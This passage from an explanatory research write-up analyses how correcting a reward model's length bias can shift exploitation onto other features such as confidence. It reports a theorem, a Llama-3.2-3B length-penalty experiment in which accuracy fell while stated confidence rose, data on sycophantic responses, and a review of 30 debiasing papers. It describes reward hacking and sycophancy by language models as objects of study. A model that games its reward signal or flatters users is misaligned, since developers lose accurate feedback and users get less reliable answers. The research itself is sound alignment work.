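A simplified version of their argument uses three features: accuracy, which people want, and length and confidence, which they don't want to reward for their own sake. Suppose the features follow a bell curve in the starting policy's responses, and the reward model gives length a weight of g. With a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting policy, removing that weight changes the policy's average on any other feature by

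−gC/λ,

where C is the feature's covariance with length in the starting policy's responses. If longer answers are less confident, with C = −0.5, g = 0.4 and λ = 0.2, the average confidence rises by 1 unit. Four starting policies can therefore respond to the same correction in four ways.

| Longer answers from the starting policy are | Effect of removing the reward for length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
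| less accurate, equally confident | accuracy rises | success |
| less accurate, less confident | accuracy and confidence rise | success with a side effect |
| more accurate, less confident | accuracy falls, confidence rises | harmful substitution |
| more accurate, equally confident | accuracy falls | overcorrection |

In all four cases, the fixed test set contains the same responses, with the same reward-model scores and the same true quality. Any measure computed from those scores is therefore the same, so it can't be used to predict which outcome will follow. These measures include ranking accuracy and most reward-model benchmarks, such as RewardBench.

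The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring true quality and the other spurious features in policies trained with and without the correction. This result is nearly true by definition, since those measurements define the outcomes. The test also works only for features that someone thought to measure.

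The formula suggests that developers could sometimes forecast substitution before training a new policy. They could sample responses from the starting policy, measure how confidence and accuracy vary with length, and predict which way each will move. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns test sets that stay the same when the starting policy changes.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

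Lamparth and colleagues tested whether substitution happens in practice by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning against a strong open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in a response and ran each setting four times.

Under the strongest penalty, the average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, dropped from 56% to 41%. Confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the original model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

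Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to exploit length moved to confidence. The results are consistent with this, but accuracy fell much more than confidence rose. Shorter answers may have left out reasoning or detail that the model needed, which would have lowered accuracy even if confidence had stayed the same. Their classification counts either case as harmful substitution because it depends on what changed, not why.

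They also measured how sycophancy varies with length, using 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. By the formula above, a length penalty should make a policy more sycophantic, but sycophancy didn't change significantly in the length-penalty experiment. The correlation found in one setting was not enough to predict the side effect in the other. This isn't clearly a failure of the theory, because the two studies measured sycophancy differently.

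Another of their experiments shows that a correction can greatly reduce the correlation between reward and length across all responses without removing it among responses to the same prompt. The second matters more because a policy chooses between responses to the same prompt. They used a published method to subtract the overall trend of reward with length from the scores of five reward models. On one set of prompts, this reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all the responses. Within prompts, however, the four most recent models then tended to give shorter responses higher rewards, and in three of them this correlation was stronger than the original one.

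Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, the policy's true quality fell in at least one setting, though in two of those the drop appeared only when Lamparth and colleagues retested the methods. Another 12 reported that the trained policy had improved, but not whether other spurious features had changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the policy's true quality. None of the 30 gave enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared without moving elsewhere, and none measured the trained policy's confidence. Most of the methods may still work, since the missing measurements don't show that they failed.

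### Forecasts and repairs

Few of these interventions test a forecast that researchers could have made before training any reward model. The clearest success is the tie formula, which uses only properties of the data and gave the right numbers in linear simulations. The single-tie predictions and the restored safety comparisons were also forecasts, but both relied on examining a trained reward model. The hotel experiments, the reweighting for style and the length penalty mainly show that developers can reduce a known bias, sometimes with drawbacks they didn't expect.

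One result suggests that forecasting before training may be hard. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) rewrote preferred answers to remove surface features such as formatting and wordiness while keeping the content. They measured how much each rewrite changed a reward model's score gap, and gave less weight to comparisons where the change was large. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 41.3% to 50.0% when they kept updating these measurements during training, but fell to 38.5% when they measured only once, before training.

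Liu and colleagues argue that whether a comparison teaches a reward model shortcuts depends on what the model has already learned. But this isn't strong evidence against forecasting shortcuts from the data or from the pretrained network's features. An untrained reward model's scores don't yet reflect any preferences, so we can't infer much from their sensitivity to formatting about what the model will learn to reward.

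A better test would combine ties with ordinary human comparisons. Researchers could measure μ and Σ for length, formatting and carefully judged honesty, then publish the weights they expect as the share of length ties varies, including any rise in the weight on formatting. Training one reward model at each of several shares would show whether the theory can predict how much a bias shrinks and which other features gain weight.
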